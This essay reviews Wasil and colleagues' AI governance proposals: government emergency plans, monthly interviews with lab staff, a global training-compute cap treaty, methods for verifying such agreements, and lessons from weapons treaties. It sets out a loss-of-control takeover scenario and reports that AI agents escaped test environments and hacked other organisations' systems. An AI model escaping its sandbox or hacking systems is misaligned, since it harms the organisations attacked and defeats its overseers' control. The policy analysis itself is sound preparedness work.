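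These stories illustrate possible emergencies but include no estimates of how likely they are. The co-authors called one detailed version of an AI takeover "quite unlikely" on its own. They listed five assumptions behind the scenarios: AI could rapidly accelerate AI research, it could develop dangerous abilities, it could become an agent with goals, its abilities could outpace methods of controlling it, and developers might be unable to choose its goals. The biological scenario requires little more than the second assumption, but the first scenario requires nearly all of them. If each had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would hold about 3% of the time. That figure is made up, and it is the chance that the conditions exist, so the chance of the disaster itself would be lower. Still, 3% is about 3,000 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil had suggested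 for loss of control a month earlier, so the first scenario can deserve a plan even if it is improbable.

### Where a warning would get lost

Suppose an engineer in the first scenario notices that the new model is doing most of her team's research. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The company had no duty to report what the engineer noticed, because she noticed it during ordinary work rather than in a safety test. She could contact the government herself, but she doesn't know whom to call or whether anyone would take her seriously.

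If she reaches a junior official, he may not know where to send the information. A senior official who receives it may not see why faster AI research, which sounds like good news for an American company, is a national security problem. Even if that official is alarmed, the government has no plan and no clear division of duties among agencies, and the model may be only days from escaping control. Wasil and colleagues thought that within 48 hours the government should halt development of the system, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts.

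Their ten recommendations address different parts of this chain:

| Recommendation | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|
| Regular interviews with company employees | Detection |
| Government auditors inside AI companies | Detection |
| A hotline staffed by people who know AI security threats | Detection and escalation |
| An AI emergency preparedness office | Detection, escalation and response |
| More expertise and awareness of threats among officials | Detection, escalation and response |
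| Written plans, with triggers for using them | Escalation and response |
| Regular drills | Escalation and response |
| Clearer duties for each agency | Response |
| International coordination | Mainly response |
| Protection of model weights | Prevention, without which most responses fail |

The preparedness office would forecast dangerous capabilities, write the plans and alert the president in an emergency. It was modeled on the White House office for pandemic preparedness, set up after COVID-19. The plans could be simple, with a flowchart and the phone numbers of people at AI companies and data centers.

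The co-authors argued that governments can invest in preparedness without affecting innovation. This is nearly true of a hotline or a drill, but not of all their proposals. They also suggested that the government might confine the most powerful models to data centers cut off from outside networks, forbid some companies from publishing model weights, or take over the most dangerous research itself. The inexpensive measures would be worth having even if the scenarios are very unlikely, but a government deciding whether to nationalize AI research would need at least a rough idea of how likely they are.

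The longer-term response they described for the first scenario included nationalization and possibly an agreement with China. In late 2024, Wasil asked other forum users about a government "Manhattan Project" for AGI and said he thought it would improve on the status quo, even if it began as a race against China. One user replied that national security officials include both careful people who have managed nuclear deterrence for decades and reckless ones who would run another Iran-Contra, the secret arms deal of the 1980s. Nobody could say which kind would end up in charge. This is a serious problem for the plan because a reckless government project would have the same dangerous technology as a reckless company, with fewer outsiders able to stop it.

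### Asking the people who build it

A separate 2024 paper by Wasil, Berglund, Reed and two others describes the interviews. A government agency would regularly question researchers at the top three to five AI companies, perhaps every month. It would ask about the most impressive capabilities they had seen, how much AI was accelerating their own work, what their biggest national security concerns were, and how seriously their company took safety. Inspectors in nuclear power and aviation already conduct similar interviews.

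An interviewer can learn things that no test was designed to find. Employees also need less courage to speak in an interview than to call a hotline, because everyone is talking to the government anyway and nobody has to decide to become a whistleblower. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, reported on a government-commissioned study that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. That year, former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising such concerns outside their companies. A promise of confidentiality from the interviewer might not be enough, so the government would probably have to override those agreements by law.

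Monthly interviews may also be too slow. If a warning sign appeared on a random day, the next interview would be about two weeks away on average. That might be soon enough for a danger that takes months to develop, but not for one that takes days, when the government would have to depend on the hotline and its auditors. Even so, the interviews would be much faster than waiting for the news to spread. When Wasil asked on LessWrong what the government would see as AI began to accelerate AI research tenfold, another researcher guessed that, if this came soon, even people who follow AI closely might take about six months to learn of it. He thought such a delay could be "pretty fatal."

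Britain's AI Security Institute funded a similar effort on a small scale, Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, which collected researchers' differing predictions about automated AI research and their ideas for measuring it. Unlike that research project, a monitoring program would require regular interviews that cover confidential work.

### What has changed since 2024

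President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed even the limited reporting duties that Wasil and his co-authors had wanted to strengthen. But his administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for adding AI to the government's guides for responding to cyber incidents. It also proposed a program for quickly lending AI specialists between agencies. This could supply extra staff in an emergency, although the plan presented it as a way to help agencies use AI. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, so Wasil's imaginary engineer would have more protection there.

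In June 2026, Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that could give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. Early access would help most in a case like the third scenario, where officials could object before a company publishes a dangerous model, and less in the first two, where the damage happens before any release.

The government soon showed that it could act quickly. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argued in October 2026 that this amounted to a licensing system, despite the order's disclaimer. Wasil and his co-authors had wanted officials to decide in advance what would trigger an intervention and who would carry it out. The Information reported that, as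 of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the administration has such a plan.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. One step in the first scenario was an AI system escaping its secure environment, which the fictional safety team still only feared in 2024. The incidents show that this step can happen, but they are much weaker evidence for the later steps, in which the system gathers resources and people can no longer stop it.

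The US military has looked to frontier AI companies for warnings. According to contracts described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies can help the Defense Department understand the risks of coming models and "avoid strategic surprise." Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this claim dubious and asked whether companies whose models had broken into other firms' networks were fit to help build the guardrails. Executives also have commercial reasons to play down a danger or to exaggerate what their next model can do. The interviews and resident auditors that Wasil proposed would let officials check what executives tell them.

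## Checking and designing international agreements on AI

Interviewers and resident auditors can tell a government what its own AI companies are doing, but they have no right to enter a rival country's data centers. A government that restrains its companies may therefore fear that competitors abroad will carry on. From 2023, Wasil worked on agreements that would bind several countries, and on ways for each country to check that the others were complying.

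### A cap on training computation

In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would bring scientists from the member countries to a closed facility to study how to control very powerful AI. It would also set two limits on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Nobody outside MAGIC could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, the "moratorium threshold." Above a lower "danger threshold," a company would have to show a regulator that the risks were acceptably low. MAGIC would not restrict training below the danger threshold.

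*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) turned these limits into a draft treaty, which Wasil also worked on. Miotti is the only author named on that paper and on the current version of *Taking control* (2023), but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, credits both papers to Miotti and Wasil.

The draft sets the danger threshold at 10^21 FLOP. Member states would have to stop civilians and armed forces from developing, possessing or using any model above 10^24 FLOP, and from building human-level AI with any amount of computation. They would declare where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips and report suspected violators to the UN Security Council. They would only have to negotiate in good faith over visits by independent evaluators and over an international agency to enforce the treaty, so a state could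 ratify it before anyone had agreed on inspections.

The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, even if neither country had an AI industry. A member could leave with six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The draft contains no penalties, but *Taking control* suggests using sanctions and export controls on advanced chips to pressure countries that stay out. The paper's timetable has a second summit considering the treaty after six months and most major AI powers signing within a year. A second summit met in Seoul in May 2024 but did not adopt a cap.

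The cap was severe, because the most powerful models of 2024 had used about 10^25 FLOP by Wasil's later figure, ten times the limit. The draft makes no exception for existing models, so members would have had to withdraw products that millions of people were using, which is much harder to negotiate than a freeze. The definitions also contain a loophole, though lawyers could fix it with one sentence. The treaty counts only 32-bit operations, while developers do most large-scale training with 16-bit or shorter numbers, so a strict reader could argue that most of a modern training run doesn't count.

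A reader of the forum post *International treaty for global compute caps* noticed that the treaty does not mention MAGIC's exemption from the cap. The reader thought an exemption would be a very bad idea because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and it is equally dangerous whether a company, an army or an international body builds it. Miotti and Wasil wanted compelling evidence of safety before MAGIC built such a system, which answers part of the objection. But MAGIC's own researchers and world leaders would judge that evidence, without the outside regulator that companies would face.

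Under the treaty, the ban would last until the agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Governments might find a fixed-term ban easier to accept, but it could expire before anyone had solved the safety problem.

### Ten ways to catch a violation

A country has little reason to obey a cap if it can't tell whether its rivals are obeying it too. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, looked for ways to detect unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. They described ten methods, grouped by what the investigating side would need:

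| Requirement | Methods |
|---|---|
| No consent from the suspected country | Satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| Access to sites | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers |
| Agreed rules for chip hardware | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting |

Energy monitoring works because a large data center needs a lot of electricity. An investigator who knows how much power reaches a site can estimate how many chips it runs and how much computation they perform. Economists have similarly compared China's reported growth with its energy use to see whether officials were exaggerating.

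Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site has about 71,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and the training run uses 40% of that capacity, the site reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 40 days. All these inputs are assumptions, and the estimate scales with them. Halving the use to 20%, for example, would double the time to about 80 days.

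The same site would exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than ten hours, and a site a hundredth of the size would exceed it in 40 days. An investigator can find a 100-megawatt site much more easily than a 1-megawatt one, so a lower cap is harder to check. Investigators also can't tell from power use whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Wasil and colleagues accepted that the method may catch only large violations and that it hasn't been proven in practice.

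Inspectors inside a data center could learn much more. They could compare the chips' identification numbers with a declared inventory, look for signs of tampering and read activity logs. They could check a random sample rather than all 71,000 chips. If 1% of the chips were undeclared or altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

This kind of counting has good precedents. New START, a nuclear arms treaty, allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each to count warheads on missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts numbered seals on containers of nuclear material so that it can tell whether anyone has opened them. But a chip that has trained an illegal model looks the same as one that hasn't. The co-authors therefore thought inspectors would probably need chips with built-in activity logs to detect a forbidden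 training run.

With chip-based reporting, the hardware itself would send an alert if, for example, somebody connected more chips than the agreement permitted. The manufacturer would build the check into the chip's firmware and drivers, the low-level software that few developers can change. The closest precedent the co-authors found was a line of Nvidia graphics cards that could detect and restrict mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that disabled the restriction on one card, and by 2022 miners had found ways around it. A government trying to evade chip-based reporting would have far more money and a stronger motive than the miners had.

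A determined government might evade any one of the ten methods, so the co-authors recommended combining them. Three methods that each caught half of all violations would together catch 88% if their failures were independent. The real figure would probably be lower, because a government that planned to cheat would try to defeat all three.

The survey leaves three large gaps. It doesn't cover enforcement, or what countries should do when they catch a violation. It suggests modifying or phasing out the chips already in circulation, which lack any reporting mechanism, but doesn't explain how. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, chips sold before a new rule would make up only an eighth of it after three years, but they could still be enough to exceed a low cap. The survey also covers only the training of models, not their use. This gap matters more now than it did in 2024 because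 developers get much of a model's ability by letting it reason for longer during use.

Two longer studies from 2025 also covered the use of models. Mauricio Baker, whom the survey's co-authors had thanked for suggestions, led *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It describes six largely independent approaches: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. Much of the technology still had to be built and tested. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argued that countries can often make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access. Governments that want an agreement soon would therefore have to accept more intrusive visits, though waiting might let them protect more of their secrets.

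*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that treaty proposals depend on tools, such as computation meters on chips, that as of April 2026 did not exist in a form governments could rely on. Scher and colleagues were more optimistic in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They believed their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, although advances in AI could weaken it. They also acknowledged that the political will did not exist. Peter Barnett, who had worked on the 2024 survey with Wasil, contributed to the draft.

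### Lessons from weapons treaties

Governments have been checking agreements on dangerous technology for decades. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five arrangements for technologies with both peaceful and military uses:

| Arrangement | Main powers | How it decides | Breach or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspects nuclear sites and reports violations to the UN Security Council | A board of 35 countries, with 13 seats for those with advanced nuclear technology | Iran's secret nuclear program |
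| START treaties | US and Russian inspections, satellite monitoring, data exchange | Both countries must agree | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Routine inspections, and short-notice ones that members can't refuse | Usually two-thirds of a 41-country council; three-quarters to stop a short-notice inspection | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
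| Wassenaar Arrangement | Lists arms and technologies whose export members should control; no inspections | Every member must agree | Critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Annual reports by members; no inspections | Conferences of members, without a strong central body | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program |

The co-authors' main lesson was that verification is essential, and their best evidence is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. It ran from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people, and produced anthrax and smallpox, some of it prepared for delivery by intercontinental missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could have found it. Western governments learned how large it was from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. An Iranian opposition group exposed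 Iran's nuclear program in 2002, before IAEA inspectors confirmed the violation. These cases support whistleblower programs, which are also much cheaper than redesigning the world's chips.

However, detecting a violation does not make a country comply. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria with its veto at the Security Council, and the case remained largely unresolved. Syria's authorities began to cooperate properly only after Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024.

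The 2015 Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) failed even though its inspections worked. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States left in 2018, partly over missiles and regional conflicts that the deal did not cover, and restored its sanctions. Iran then gradually stopped keeping its commitments. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and UN sanctions came back into force that September.

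New START has ended as well. Russia suspended its participation because of Western support for Ukraine, not because of a dispute over counting warheads. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, and it expired on February 5, 2026. Its inspections are still a useful technical model for inspecting data centers, but they could not preserve the treaty once relations between the two countries collapsed. Besides inspections, an AI agreement would need continuing benefits for its members and an agreed response to violations. The paper suggests sharing the benefits of safe AI, as the IAEA does with peaceful nuclear technology.

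The paper gives two reasons why the United States rejected a protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. The reason in the case study is that the protocol would not catch cheaters, and the reason in the list of lessons is that the United States wanted to protect proprietary information. Both are correct. Ambassador Donald Mahley told the other negotiators that July that the draft would not improve their ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. AI companies and intelligence agencies could easily raise both objections to data center inspections. The paper also wrongly attributes the protocol to VEREX, a group of experts that only studied possible measures. A later group negotiated the text.

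Decision rules matter more for AI than for most weapons because the technology changes quickly. If every member had to agree to a change, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a single country could keep a computation limit in place long after better algorithms had made it useless. Miotti's draft treaty requires members to review the cap every year but sets no voting threshold for changing it. The planned agency would eventually take over that decision, so its voting rules are one of the most important questions the draft leaves to later negotiations. Wasil and colleagues suggested giving the leading AI powers permanent seats or extra votes in such an agency, alongside representation for the rest of the world.

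### China and an American AGI project

The United States and China would both have to join any serious cap. In "US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance" (2024), Wasil and Tim Durgin collected public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries. They found experts on each side who worried about AGI, AI rapidly improving itself and systems escaping human control. This shows that both countries have people who could discuss the problem with each other. It is weak evidence of what their governments would sign, since experts can express concern publicly without giving anything up.

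Wasil also followed his own advice about arguing from US interests when he discussed China. In late 2024 he pointed out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union and that the first Trump administration had helped broker the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. Leaders who are tough on China could therefore still sign an agreement with it if the agreement clearly served the United States and both sides could verify it. Reagan is the better example, because the Abraham Accords were not a deal with a rival. But an AI agreement would be harder to verify, because nobody can yet count training runs as reliably as Reagan's negotiators could count missiles.

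One forum user told Wasil that governments might restrain AI companies without first reaching an international agreement. Neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party would want a company to build something that could remove it from power, so each would restrain its own companies and then have a reason to cooperate on restraining everyone else. That would make verification less urgent, but only if both governments believed that AGI would be uncontrollable. The user conceded that their leaders did not yet fully understand this.

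In November 2024, by contrast, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended above all a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to Berg and Ho's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* Wasil preferred a government project to the existing race among companies because a company that discovers a serious danger can do little to stop its competitors, whereas a government project could slow down, investigate and take the problem directly to the president. He also thought it could negotiate with other countries more easily, and he expected it to have stricter security. He said that he had not thought about the question much and that such a project was not necessarily the best thing to advocate.

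Wasil received several objections besides the worry that reckless officials might take charge. One user expected that a project meant to beat China would turn into subsidies for many companies, with strong institutional momentum to continue dangerous work in secret. Wasil asked what the government should demand in return for the money, and the user suggested full visibility into the companies' work. Another user had once favored centralization but had become nervous about the secrecy. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging the projects would be bad because it would concentrate power. Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could bring forward the growth in training computation by two years, which would leave less time to negotiate an agreement.

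The objection about secrecy is particularly serious for Wasil's other proposals, because secrecy could make any international agreement harder to verify. Foreign inspectors would find it much harder to visit a secret military project than a company's data center, and China would have good reason to doubt American promises about what was happening inside. Wasil may still be right that a national project would make it easier to start negotiations.

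The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement limited how anyone trains a model.

Chip tracking has advanced mainly because the United States wants to stop chips from being smuggled to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips, and by that December Nvidia had built optional software that could verify a chip's location. A treaty could use the same technology, but China is unlikely to trust a system designed to enforce American export controls against it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the company's chips.

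On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The hotline in the 2023 draft treaty would have carried similar warnings between national leaders. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign the Paris Call, so neither has committed under it to warn the other. China did sign the statement from the February 2025 Paris AI summit, but the United States did not.
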